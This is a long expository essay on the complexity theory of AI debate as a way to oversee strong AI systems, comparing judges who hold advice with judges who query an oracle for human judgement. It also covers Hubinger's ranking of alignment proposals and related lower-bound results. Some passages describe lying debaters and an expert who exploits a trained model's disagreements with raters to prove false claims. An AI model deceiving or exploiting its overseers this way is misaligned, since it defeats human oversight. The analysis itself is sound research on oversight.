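Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate with so few reads. The proof starts with an ordinary debate whose judge holds public advice. Her program, with the advice hardwired, is a circuit of polynomial size m that reads the question and the debate. Alice and Bob debate as before. Then Alice writes the value of every gate in the judge's circuit as it would compute its verdict on that debate, and Bob names a gate. The judge checks only that gate instead of running her program, so she reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or 3 log₂ n + 3 if m = n³.

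She still needs the advice to know what kind of gate Bob has named and where its inputs come from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that all parties know the circuit, and DQC does not count the judge's use of it. Under the mapping, then, DQC counts each bit of new material she reads but not her background knowledge, however long the handbook is.

For the converse, suppose that ℓ = a log₂ n reads are enough for some constant a. Over all possible runs, the judge can read fewer than 2^ℓ = nᵃ positions, but the debate might be much longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the debaters can skip any round the judge cannot read in any run. The honest debater assumes some reply from the opponent in that round, say a 0, and continues. The honest strategy still wins because the opponent could have replied that way. The debate then has at most nᵃ rounds.

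The judge can be written as a lookup table. For each sequence of bits she could have read so far, the table gives the next position to read, and for each complete sequence it gives the verdict. The table has polynomial length, so it can be her advice. A polynomial-time program can follow the table, and the debate has polynomial length, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

For the odd-or-even question, such a table takes about 24 megabytes. It stores the judge's choice of position at 2²³ − 1 points, with 22 bits per choice, and 2²³ verdicts of one bit each. This is very wasteful, since the procedure itself fits in a few sentences, but it works for any procedure with 23 reads. The string in this proof contains only the judge's method and no facts about the subject of the question.

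The table also shows that some functions need many reads. For yes/no functions on 20-bit questions, the table for a judge who makes 15 reads has fewer than 590,000 bits, but there are 1,048,576 questions to answer. By the counting argument of the previous section, nearly every such function needs a judge who makes at least 16 reads, and reading the whole question takes only 20. Debate therefore saves the judge a lot of reading only when the function has some pattern that a small circuit can capture.

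### Why the class is nonuniform

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for PSPACE/poly because they define DQC for one function on questions of one fixed length, not because they were trying to model what judges know. In their usage, a problem has DQC at most O(log n) if a suitable judge exists for each n, and the judge for 501-bit questions need not have anything in common with the judge for 500-bit questions.

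In the unary halting problem, at each length n, either the answer is always "no", or it is "yes" exactly when all n bits are ones. The first case needs no reads. The second has a circuit of n − 1 AND gates, so log₂ n + 3 reads are enough. The problem has a very low DQC at every length, although no program can determine which of the two judges to use at each length. Because the problem is undecidable, a class that contains it cannot be PSPACE.

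In their abstract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe PSPACE/poly as the class of problems that debate can efficiently decide, but in their introduction they write that debate with polynomial length and polynomial-time judges equals PSPACE. The first statement is true if the judge has advice, and the second is true if the judge is a single uniform program. If we required one program to write out the judge's table for every n in polynomial time, the same proofs would give PSPACE.

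So the theorem shows what a debate could achieve if real judges had an advice string, but it does not show that they have anything like one.

### How many reads for a million bits

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the number of queries guaranteed to be enough depends on both the length of the question and the size of the judge's circuit. They conclude that checking a question of a million bits takes "only around 20 queries", whatever the complexity of the problem, but 20 is the lower bound, log₂ of a million.

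| Gates in the judge's circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Reads that suffice |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |

Drucker notes that a problem solvable with S bits of memory has a debate whose judge is a circuit of about S² gates, up to logarithmic factors. For a problem that needs a million bits of memory, this gives 43 reads plus a few more. Some problems need only a smaller circuit. For example, deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, yet a circuit of size proportional to n can judge debates about it. The figure of 20 is therefore too low for many problems, but the number of reads is still in the dozens.

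It would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs even a few more than 20 reads. If someone showed that a problem in NP has DQC at least log₂ n + 6, which is 26 reads at a million bits, the cross-examination bound would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

Coin tosses do not help much either. If the answer depends on every bit, a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time must still make at least log₂ n − 3 reads. The proof uses two questions that differ in only one bit and have opposite answers, and a single debate in which Alice plays honestly for one question and Bob plays honestly for the other. A judge who never reads that bit sees the same thing in both cases, so she must be wrong in one of them. Irving and colleagues' example of the coin that nobody reveals has the same structure.

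This is consistent with an older result that seems to contradict it. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that debates decide exactly PSPACE when the judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. That count excludes bits of the question, which the judge may read in full. The judge may also accept a false claim with some fixed probability. Because the judge is a uniform program, the class has no "/poly".

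The small number of reads, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as strong theoretical support for debate as a practical method, is correct but leaves out much of the work of human oversight. Of the 23 reads in the odd-or-even example, 20 tell the judge where to look, and the other three let her check one logical step. A machine could do all of this. If a person's judgement matters, it has to be in the circuit already, and nobody has a circuit that gives a chemist's verdict on an arbitrary debate.

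Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem a related case in which the judge is a large language model or another opaque system whose structure the debaters cannot exploit. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box. Cross-examination needs a judge whose circuit Bob can see, since otherwise he cannot name a faulty gate.

### A catalogue in which the human has no advice

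Debate is one of several proposals for supervising strong AI systems, and Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares them by complexity class. He assumes a human who can solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it, and models with unlimited computing power that the human can consult during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human has to know that the model is optimal but need not be able to check its answers.

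| Class | Proposals that reach at least this class |
|---|---|
| P | imitation learning |
| PSPACE | debate; amplification with plain messages; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| EXP (exponential time) | market making |
| NEXP (exponential time to check a witness) | debate with cross-examination |
| R (anything a program can decide, given unlimited time) | amplification with pointers; market making with pointers |

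In imitation learning, the model copies the human. In amplification, it copies a human who can ask the model for help, and in the approval-based version that human scores the model's answers. Recursive reward modelling trains a model to predict the ratings of a human who has such help, then trains an agent on those predictions. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination here lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, which is a different rule from the one above.

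The proofs for amplification show why plain messages give PSPACE and pointers give R. The human receives the full state of a computation, carries out one step, and passes the new state to the model, which is trained to do the same. With plain messages, the state has to be short enough for her to read, so the computation can use only polynomial memory. A pointer lets her refer to a text without reading all of it, so she can take one step of a computation whose memory is far too large for her to read. The method then reaches every problem that a program can decide. All the entries in the list are lower bounds, and Hubinger later marked it as out of date. A follow-up post raised the bound for amplification with plain messages to EXP.

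Hubinger's human is the uniform judge of the first section, with a time limit but no advice. We can add advice as we did for debate, by having the human who holds aₙ train her models on (x, aₙ) instead of x alone. Each lower bound then carries over to the same class with polynomial advice. For imitation learning, this gives P/poly, so a model that copies a human with advice can solve problems that no copy of Hubinger's human can.

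Some commenters objected to the optimal models in the definition. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models, and safety arguments about them do not cover the systems we can build. (This assumes that P ≠ PSPACE.) Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, and that he trusts a learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would reach the best policy with unlimited resources. The debate theorems above depend on the same idealisation, because their debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge with advice also has to trust that the string is correct. In Hubinger's setting, a model trained to optimality on a wrong string would solve the wrong problem.

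## Advice compared with an oracle for human judgement

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and several later papers represent human judgement as an oracle, which the judge consults one question at a time. Theorists of debate do not usually model what people know as advice.

### The oracle model

In this model, human judgement is a function O that takes a question of ℓ bits and returns one bit. A program can query O in a single step but has no other way to learn about it. The task under dispute is a program M that queries O as it runs. M stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language, and each query stands for a point where the instructions call for somebody's judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions. According to Geoffrey Irving, such models assume that running M in full would give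 a safe answer but would take too many resources.

For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M's instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep the trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. O decides whether a study has a clear flaw.

The debaters and the judge can all query O. A debater's query represents a model predicting, from its training, what a person would say. The judge's query represents asking an actual person, so only her queries take human time. The main result is that two debaters can settle any polynomial-time computation with access to O while the judge makes only a constant number of queries. They use the same cross-examination as with a circuit, except that Bob names a faulty step instead of a faulty gate.

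People disagree, so a second version lets O answer at random. Alice might estimate that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. The number of queries does not depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in the raters' opinions. Even with K = 1, the published protocol polls raters about 20 million times, although a formally verified version of the proof uses different constants.

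### How much each can hold

An oracle can have a separate answer for each of the 2^ℓ questions of length ℓ, which is about 10³⁰ answers for 100-bit questions. An advice string has only polynomially many bits, so by the counting argument it cannot reproduce most oracles.

An oracle can easily encode any advice string. A set S of strings is sparse if, for some polynomial p, it contains at most p(n) strings of each length n. An oracle for S answers "yes" to the strings in S and "no" to all others, so a sparse oracle answers "yes" to only a tiny fraction of long strings. P/poly is exactly the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide by querying a sparse oracle.

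A sparse oracle S can be replaced with advice. Suppose M takes at most t(n) steps on an n-bit question. Its queries then have at most t(n) bits. Let the advice aₙ be a list of all the strings in S of length at most t(n). Because S is sparse, this list has polynomial length. Whenever M would have queried the oracle, it searches the list instead.

A sparse oracle S can replace advice. Pad each advice string with a 1 and then zeros until aₙ has exactly f(n) bits, for some polynomial f. Write the strings in order as one infinite sequence, a₁a₂a₃…, and let S contain the string of k ones exactly when the k-th bit of the sequence is 1. S is sparse because it has at most one string of each length. Given an n-bit question, a program works out where aₙ begins, queries its f(n) bits, and proceeds as if given the advice. If f(n) = n², the first 99 strings occupy 328,350 bits, so for a 100-bit question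 the program makes 10,000 queries, from k = 328,351 to k = 338,350.

Suppose the chemist can phone a colleague who knows which compounds are controlled substances. He says "yes" to a few thousand compounds out of an astronomical number, so a printed list could replace him. A colleague who says "yes" half the time may also be replaceable. If he says "yes" exactly when a molecule has an odd number of carbon atoms, a small circuit computes his answers, and a description of that circuit can serve as advice. Advice fails to replace a colleague only when his answers have no short description.

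Human judgement probably has a shorter description than a full table of answers, and the interpretation of the oracle model depends on this. The debaters have to predict O using what training stored in a fixed number of weights. If a 16-gigabyte network can predict the raters' verdicts, then a 16-gigabyte string can encode them. The theorems about debate hold for every oracle, including patternless ones that no model could learn, so they are more general than their intended use requires. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate acknowledges that assuming very accurate predictions on every query may overestimate AI systems.

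### Reading a string and asking questions

A judge can read all of her advice and show it to the debaters. An oracle gives her one answer per query, and nobody can inspect its contents, so it can hold information that she cannot obtain.

A comment under Aaronson's blog post *Doing my oracle duty* (2010) describes how to hide a bit in an oracle. A string of length n is chosen at random. If the bit is 1, the string is put in the oracle's set, and if it is 0, the set contains no strings of that length. A judge who does not know the string can only guess. For n = 100, her chance of finding it in a million queries is less than 10⁻²⁴. If the same bit were in her advice, she could read it in one step.

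An untrusted expert can help when the bit is 1, because he can name the string in the set and the judge can check it with one query. When the bit is 0, he can only assert that none of the 2ⁿ strings is in the set, and the judge cannot check them all. With two debaters, Alice can claim that the set is empty, and Bob can name a string in it if she is lying.

Opacity also affects the bit count in Debate Query Complexity, because a query to O acts as a gate with ℓ inputs. To check that gate, the judge has to read all ℓ inputs and ask a person.

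### What one expert can prove

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whichever oracle that is.

A judge with advice and one untrusted expert can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This extends the theorem IP = PSPACE, that one such expert can convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. As with debate, we treat (x, aₙ) as the question and apply the ordinary interactive proof. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory that holds aₙ can compute the highest probability with which any expert makes the judge accept, and answer "yes" if it is above 1/2.

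This also shows that the class is PSPACE/poly whether or not the judge's soundness guarantee must hold when the advice is wrong. The converse needs the guarantee only for correct advice, and the interactive proof provides it for every advice string. A judge with wrong advice reaches the right conclusion about the pair but may still be wrong about x.

The theorem can fail with an oracle. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in co-NP has no interactive proof. A problem is in co-NP if its "no" answers have witnesses that a computer can check in polynomial time. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, extended the result to several experts whom the judge questions separately. Their problem is to decide whether an oracle A returns "yes" for every string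 of length n.

Suppose A answers "yes" on all 2ⁿ strings of length n, and an honest expert convinces the judge of it. She makes at most p queries in any run, so some string x comes up in at most a fraction p/2ⁿ of her runs. Now suppose A's answer on x is changed to "no". The correct answer to the problem becomes "no", but an expert who keeps replying as before still convinces her, except perhaps in the runs where she asks about x. If n = 100 and she makes a million queries, that is fewer than one run in 10²⁴. If no expert could convince her in the first place, A can stay as it was, because she already fails on a true claim. Fortnow and colleagues repeat this for every possible judge, using a new length each time.

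A program with polynomial memory can solve this problem by querying all the strings in turn. Two debaters can settle it with one query, because Bob names x. Advice also makes the problem trivial because the question depends only on n, as in the unary halting problem.

The proof of IP = PSPACE breaks down with an oracle for human judgement because it uses algebra. It turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The polynomial agrees with the formula on zeros and ones, but it also has values at other numbers. The expert makes claims about the polynomial, and the judge tests them at random points of a large finite field, such as the integers modulo a big prime. False claims nearly always fail, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. At the end, the judge has to evaluate the formula's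 polynomial at such points herself.

Advice causes no difficulty here, because its bits are constants in the formula. But an oracle is defined only on strings of zeros and ones. Suppose it takes one-bit questions, with O(0) = a and O(1) = b. The natural polynomial is a(1 − z) + bz, whose value at z = 5 is 5b − 4a, so the judge needs both answers to compute it. For ℓ-bit questions, she may need all 2^ℓ answers. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason why the protocol does not relativise.

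In the early 1990s, complexity theorists argued about whether algebra was the real reason that IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani attributed it to local checkability, the fact that one can verify a computation by inspecting small pieces of it. Fortnow replied in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that local checkability does relativise if the machines have reasonable access to the oracle. He also showed that IP = PSPACE holds relative to oracles that already include an algebraic extension. His view fits debate, which relies on local checks and uses no algebra.

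The debate theorem relativises because the halving protocol still works with an oracle. If the final disputed step is a query, the judge makes that query herself. However, the queries must have polynomial length so that she can write them down. A program with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, and Fortnow points out that it can make exponentially long queries if the space for writing them does not count towards its memory.

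The same pattern appears for NEXP, the problems whose witnesses take exponential time to check.

| Who argues before the judge | What she can decide with advice | Does the theorem without advice hold relative to every oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| one expert | PSPACE/poly | no |
| two cooperating experts, questioned separately | NEXP/poly | no |
| two opposed debaters | PSPACE/poly | yes, for queries of polynomial length |
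| two opposed debaters who can question copies of each other | NEXP/poly | yes, for queries of polynomial length |

A recent result gives a more natural example than the problem about all strings of length n. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, consider the problem of deciding whether one function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another, given only oracle access to both. A quantum algorithm can detect the correlation with one query, but no single expert can prove it to an ordinary polynomial-time judge. Aaronson and colleagues had shown that, relative to any oracle, several experts questioned separately can prove the result of any efficient quantum computation. Together, these results give the first oracle relative to which several cooperating experts can prove more than a single expert can.

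### Must a safety result relativise?

Irving, in a forum comment, and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute both claim that interactive proofs are interesting for AI oversight only if they relativise. The argument is that a human judge resembles an oracle. Other people can ask her questions, but nobody has a circuit for her, so nobody can turn her judgement into a polynomial. She can't supply the polynomial's values herself, because she can't judge a catalyst whose description is a list of field elements. The theorem IP = PSPACE suggests that one untrusted expert is as good as two opposed debaters, but with a human judge only the theorem about two debaters still holds.

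The team offers relativisation as a heuristic and a necessary condition. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because giving everyone an oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the debaters' intuition. The condition also does not apply when the judge is a program whose code is available.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept the condition but try to use only one expert, because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method works for all computations. If the result depends on every one of many queries to a random oracle, the judge has to check them all. The paper therefore gives protocols for two special cases.

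One case is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If an expert must give false answers to more than 1% of the queries to change the result, a judge who checks 500 random queries finds a false answer with probability above 99%. The full protocols also require the expert to commit to the answers in advance, because later queries can depend on earlier answers. The other case is an oracle that is a polynomial of low degree, where a single query is enough against experts limited to polynomial time. Any database can be written as such a polynomial, but the judge needs access to the polynomial version.

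Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is unreliable, so a result that depends on a few answers means little. They add that asking several people each question can make a task robust. The requirement is reasonable for the caffeine study, where misjudging one trial out of hundreds should not reverse the conclusion.

Spot checks do not work for the paper's opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. A contract with 1,000 passages passes only if all 1,000 judgements are "yes". Suppose five raters judge each passage and the majority decides. Three false answers out of 5,000 are enough to hide a bad passage, so spot checks would have to cover about 1,700 answers. Asking one rater about every passage would take only 1,000. A debate avoids this search because Bob names the bad passage.

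### Rules, facts and case-by-case judgement

Advice is a good model of rules and facts that someone can write down, such as the rules of chess, a table of boiling points or a list of controlled compounds. The oracle is a better model of judgements that people can make when they see a case but cannot reduce to a rule, such as whether a flaw in a study is serious enough to exclude the study.

The models also differ in what makes an answer right. With an oracle, the problem is defined in terms of O: the correct answer on x is whatever M outputs when O answers its queries. If the raters change their minds, the correct answer changes too. With advice, the problem comes first, and the string may be wrong about it. An oracle therefore suits questions that human judgement settles, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable. Advice suits the chemist's question, because the catalyst yields a left-handed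 or a right-handed product whatever anyone thinks. (The 2023 model also lets O include search results and sensor readings, and for these the distinction is less clear.)

Many tasks need both advice and an oracle. A judge who has advice and can query an oracle O can use two debaters to decide any problem in PSPACE/poly relative to O, because the proofs for advice and for oracles combine without change. In the caffeine study example, a long manual of quality criteria would be the advice, and applying a criterion to a particular study would be a query.

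Training a model to imitate the raters turns an oracle into advice, because the model's weights are a string that describes a circuit. The single-expert theorem then applies again, since the judge's computer can evaluate the circuit's polynomial. But the expert proves only that the model would approve the answer. If he can find a question on which the model disagrees with the raters, he can prove a claim that they would reject.

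## What reasoning cannot supply and what advice cannot replace

If knowledge and reasoning time are different resources, neither should be able to replace the other. For advice and computation, we can prove this. Some problems become easy with a little advice, although no amount of computing solves them. There are also problems that computing can solve but that no polynomial-length advice makes easy. However, every problem that theorists have proved to be beyond all polynomial-length advice needs far more computing than a debate before a polynomial-time judge can capture. For problems that need less computing, they have only conditional results.

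### Bits that no program can work out

Suppose we toss a coin once for each length n, and the correct answer to every n-bit question is "yes" if it lands heads and "no" if it lands tails. One bit of advice per length then settles every question, as it does for the unary halting problem. Without advice, almost certainly no program can solve the problem, because there are only countably many programs and each matches the coin at every length with probability zero.

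The counting argument for advice strings shows that a short program almost certainly cannot store the coin tosses in compressed form, however long it runs. Expert debaters do not help either, because even with unlimited computing power they cannot compute a coin toss.

Few entries in the chemist's handbook are like the result of a coin toss. If a boiling point follows from the laws of physics, enough computing would supply it, and the handbook only saves her the work. Whether a government lists a compound as a controlled substance is closer to a coin toss, because it depends on what a committee decided.

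### A table too hard for any handbook

Some problems require computation that no polynomial-length advice can replace, and Shannon's counting argument lets us construct one. It shows that nearly every yes/no function on n-bit questions needs a circuit with more than 2ⁿ/(10n) nodes. For each n, we can write every function as a table of its 2ⁿ answers, put the tables in alphabetical order, and choose the first one that no circuit with at most 2ⁿ/(10n) nodes computes. The problem whose answers at each length n come from the chosen table has no polynomial-size circuits, so it lies outside P/poly.

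A program with exponential memory can decide it by going through the tables in order and testing each one against every circuit of the given size. The program stores only one table and one circuit at a time, which for 20-bit questions take 131 kilobytes and about 18 kilobytes. The search takes a great deal of time, however, because the program may have to test a table against as many as 10^44,200 circuits.

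The problem is contrived, but its hardness carries over to more natural ones. Regular expressions are search patterns that programmers use to describe sets of texts. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that if the patterns include a shorthand for writing a subpattern twice in a row, then deciding whether two patterns match exactly the same texts is as hard as any problem that exponential memory can solve. A polynomial-length handbook for comparing such patterns would therefore yield one for the contrived problem, so no such handbook exists.

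Exponential time is a tighter limit than exponential memory, and the results proved for it are weaker. A lemma in Buhrman, Fortnow and Santhanam, *Unconditional Lower Bounds Against Advice*, shows that for any fixed polynomial, such as n², EXP contains a problem that no polynomial-time program can solve with a handbook of that length. At n = 100, the handbook has 10,000 bits. Pairing each of the first seven programs (in general, the first log₂ n) in a list of all such programs with every possible handbook produces fewer than 2^10,003 pairs, and each pair gives some answer to every question.

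We now choose the correct answers so that every pair gets at least one question wrong. On question 1, we choose the answer that fewer pairs give, which eliminates at least half of them. We do the same on question 2 with the remaining pairs, and so on. After 10,003 questions no pair is left. Exponential time is enough to do this, and as n grows the list comes to include every program.

However, this method cannot produce a problem outside P/poly. It fixes the answers to only 10,003 of the 2¹⁰⁰ questions. If the answer to all the others is "no", a handbook of 10,003 bits is all the judge needs. So a problem built to be unsolvable with a handbook of n² bits can be solved with one barely longer than that.

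Buhrman, Fortnow and Santhanam use the lemma to prove that, for any fixed c, NEXP contains a problem that a judge cannot decide with n^c bits of advice, even if an expert sends her a witness to check. Nobody had previously proved this even for n^0.01 bits.

The question is open for handbooks of arbitrary polynomial length. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, note that theorists widely believe that NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size but have not proved it even for NEXP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that n × n chess without a limit on the number of moves is as hard as any problem in EXP. Yet nobody has ruled out a polynomial-length handbook that would let an amateur work out, in polynomial time, who wins from any position.

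### If a handbook could replace search

Karp and Lipton asked whether advice could make NP problems easy. The course slides *Circuit complexity* quote a passage in which they imagine that P and NP differ and yet, for each length ℓ, a very short program solves every instance of that length in ℓ² steps. A judge with these programs would have prior knowledge but limited time, and she could decide these instances without being given witnesses.

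The Karp–Lipton theorem shows that if NP is contained in P/poly, every debate with a fixed number of statements can be cut to two, so the polynomial hierarchy collapses to Σ₂P.

The proof can use the three-table wedding problem. Every NP problem translates into it in polynomial time, so a handbook for this problem would work for all of them.

The host can look up in the handbook only whether a seating plan exists, but she can use those answers to find one. She invents three extra guests who have all quarrelled with one another, so each must sit at a different table. To test whether Anna can sit at the first table, she pretends that Anna has quarrelled with the extras at the other two and checks the handbook to see whether a plan still exists. If not, she tries the next table. Once Anna has a table, the host keeps Anna's pretended quarrels and places the next guest the same way. For fifty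 guests this takes about a hundred questions. She then checks the finished plan against the list of real quarrels.

If the handbook is wrong, the last check keeps her from accepting a plan that does not work, but she may still miss a plan that would work.

Suppose the bride's mother may seat her own relatives in any way that keeps quarrelling pairs apart, and we ask whether the host can then always seat everyone else. The answer is "yes" if, for every seating u she chooses, some plan v completes it. In a debate, Bob would now speak first by naming u, and Alice would reply with v.

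If NP is in P/poly, Alice can speak first. She hands the judge a circuit C that takes any u and searches for a plan, using the procedure above. Bob then names u, and the judge runs C on it and checks the plan that comes out. If the mother's choice always leaves a plan, a correct C of polynomial size exists by assumption, and it succeeds on every u. If some choice leaves no plan, Bob names it, and no circuit can produce a plan that passes the check. So

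for all u there exists v such that R(x, u, v)

has the same truth value as

there exists C such that for all u, R(x, u, C(x, u)),

where x is the question and R is any polynomial-time check.

In a three-statement debate, Alice speaks, Bob replies, and Alice replies to him. She can now replace her reply with a circuit that computes it and send the circuit with her opening statement, which leaves two statements. Repeating this swap shortens any debate with a fixed number of statements to two, but each swap lengthens the statements. If every swap cubes the length, ten swaps turn n into n^59,049, which is impractical but polynomial. If the number of swaps grows with n, the length is no longer polynomial, so the theorem does not shorten the long debates that decide PSPACE.

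Most theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. No one has proved this, but no one has found a collapse in several decades either. If they are right, no handbook of polynomial length, whatever it contains, lets a hurried judge solve every NP problem without witnesses. If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses all the way to P, and the judge can solve NP problems without a handbook or an expert.

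### A proof that works either way

In 1982, Ravi Kannan used the conditional theorem to prove an unconditional one. His paper, *Circuit-size Lower Bounds and Non-reducibility to Sparse Sets*, shows that for each fixed k, some problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has no circuits of size n^k.

He needed a hard problem that a short debate can decide, and a scaled-down version of the first hard table will do. If the answer depends on only about a constant times log n of the question's bits, the table has polynomial length and a debater can write it out. Alice states a table, claims that it is the first one that no circuit of size n^k computes, and points to a "yes" at the entry for the question. Bob replies with either a circuit that computes her table or an earlier table that he claims is hard. If he gives an earlier table, Alice answers with a circuit for it. The judge can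 check the circuits against the tables, so three statements are enough.

Lipton (2010) explains in *A Problem With Proving Problems Are Hard* that Kannan got the debate down to two statements by considering both possibilities. If NP does not have polynomial-size circuits, the seating problem is itself hard, and a debate about it needs only one statement. If NP does have them, the Karp–Lipton theorem shortens the debate about the table from three statements to two. Lipton compares this to John Littlewood's proof of a theorem in number theory, which uses one argument if the Riemann hypothesis is true and another if it is false.

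For any fixed polynomial limit on a judge's time and the length of her handbook, there is a problem she cannot decide alone but could decide after a two-statement debate. Hearing that debate may take her longer than the limit. The proof does not show which of the two problems it considers is hard. The same argument, with exponentially long statements and a judge who has time to read them, gives a problem outside P/poly.

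### If a handbook could replace the debaters

For a judge who already holds advice, debate adds power only if PSPACE/poly is larger than P/poly. The two classes are equal exactly when every problem in PSPACE is in P/poly. If they are equal, PSPACE is contained in P/poly because PSPACE/poly contains PSPACE. Conversely, suppose every problem in PSPACE is in P/poly, and let L be in PSPACE/poly. Then there are a PSPACE problem A and polynomial-length advice strings aₙ such that an input x of length n is in L exactly when (x, aₙ) is in A. Since A is in P/poly, a judge given both aₙ and the advice for A can decide L in polynomial time without a debate.

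Nobody has proved that PSPACE is not in P/poly, so a polynomial-time judge with the right advice might be able to decide any problem in PSPACE without the debaters. Even a proof that P ≠ PSPACE would not settle this, since the right advice might exist even if no polynomial-time program could write it.

The main evidence that PSPACE is not in P/poly is another conditional theorem. If PSPACE is in P/poly, then PSPACE = MA. MA, named for Merlin (the expert) and Arthur (the judge), is the class of problems for which the expert sends the judge a single message, and she then tosses coins and decides, with the same limits on error as in an interactive proof.

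The proof starts from the fact that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof. The honest expert in that proof can compute his replies using polynomial memory, which *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* lists among the known bounds. Deciding whether the next bit of a reply is a 1, given the conversation so far, is therefore a PSPACE problem. By assumption, such problems have polynomial-size circuits, so some polynomial-size circuit gives all the honest expert's replies.

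The expert sends the judge this circuit and leaves. The judge then conducts the conversation alone, tossing her coins, entering her questions into the circuit and reading its outputs. The slides *Tighter Circuit Lower Bounds for MA* summarize this as "Use a Circuit as Merlin in IP."

If the claim is true, the honest circuit makes her accept with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, any circuit the expert sends is just one strategy for answering her questions. Soundness holds against every strategy, so she accepts with probability at most 1/3. This shows that PSPACE is contained in MA. The reverse containment always holds, because a program can try all messages and coin tosses while reusing its memory.

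For example, if advice could replace debate, a grandmaster whom the chess amateur does not trust could give her a single program, and without further help she could use it to become nearly certain whether White has a forced win. Debates with polynomially many statements would also be no more powerful than debates with two, because a two-statement debate can decide any problem in MA. Theorists find this even harder to believe than the collapse in the Karp–Lipton theorem, which is why they are confident that a judge with a handbook still gains from a long debate.

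The same trick does not work with NP in place of PSPACE. In the standard interactive proof, the expert has to count seating plans to convince a judge that a wedding has none, and counting seems to be harder than NP. A small circuit for NP problems might therefore be unable to compute the expert's answers.

According to *The Power of Natural Properties as Oracles*, EXP and NEXP would each equal MA if they had polynomial-size circuits. EXP would then lie inside Σ₂P. If P also equaled NP, Σ₂P would shrink to P, and EXP would equal P. But EXP is known to be larger than P. So proving that EXP has polynomial-size circuits, and thus that advice can replace exponential computing, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

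### One expert with an exponentially long message

Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf (1998) used a collapse of this kind in *Nonrelativizing Separations* to prove unconditionally that MA_EXP contains problems outside P/poly. MA_EXP is the version of MA in which the expert's message may be exponentially long and the judge has exponential time.

Their own proof combines the collapse of EXP to MA with Kannan's theorem. A variant using PSPACE needs only results we have already proved. Suppose every problem in MA_EXP had a polynomial-length handbook. A judge with exponential time can solve any PSPACE problem by herself, so PSPACE would have such handbooks too, and PSPACE would equal MA.

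Comparing search patterns needs exponential memory. If we add exponentially many blank spaces to the end of each question, the program uses the same memory as before, but that memory is now only polynomial in the length of the padded question. The padded problem is therefore in PSPACE, and so in MA. A judge with exponential time can add the blanks herself and then follow the MA procedure, so the original problem is in MA_EXP. By our supposition, it then has a polynomial-length handbook. We know it has none, so the supposition is false.

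The theorem depends on the algebra behind IP = PSPACE, and it fails relative to some oracles. Buhrman and colleagues construct an oracle relative to which every problem in MA_EXP can be solved in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice. So if the judge consults an oracle for human judgement, we cannot assume that one expert's long message gives her more than a handbook would.

### Two experts who each write one document

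In the complexity class S₂P, two experts each give the judge one document of polynomial length without seeing the other's. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Whichever of them is right has a document that convinces the judge no matter what the other writes. Gajulapalli and colleagues call such documents irrefutable.

For example, a host might ask whether the largest group of guests with no quarrels among them has an odd number of members. Each expert submits a group. The judge discards any group that contains a quarrel and answers based on the size of the larger remaining group. If the maximum is 17, Alice can submit a group of 17, and Bob cannot find a bigger one. If it is 18, Bob can submit a group of 18.

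Both conditional theorems have versions for this class. In the Karp–Lipton proof, the seating Bob should name does not depend on Alice's circuit, so the two can write at the same time, and the hierarchy collapses to S₂P. In a stronger version, the experts write before they see the question. If PSPACE had polynomial-length handbooks, each debater could hand over a circuit that plays their side of the debate, and the judge could run the two circuits against each other, so PSPACE would equal S₂P. Debate uses no algebra, so this argument still works with an oracle for human judgement.

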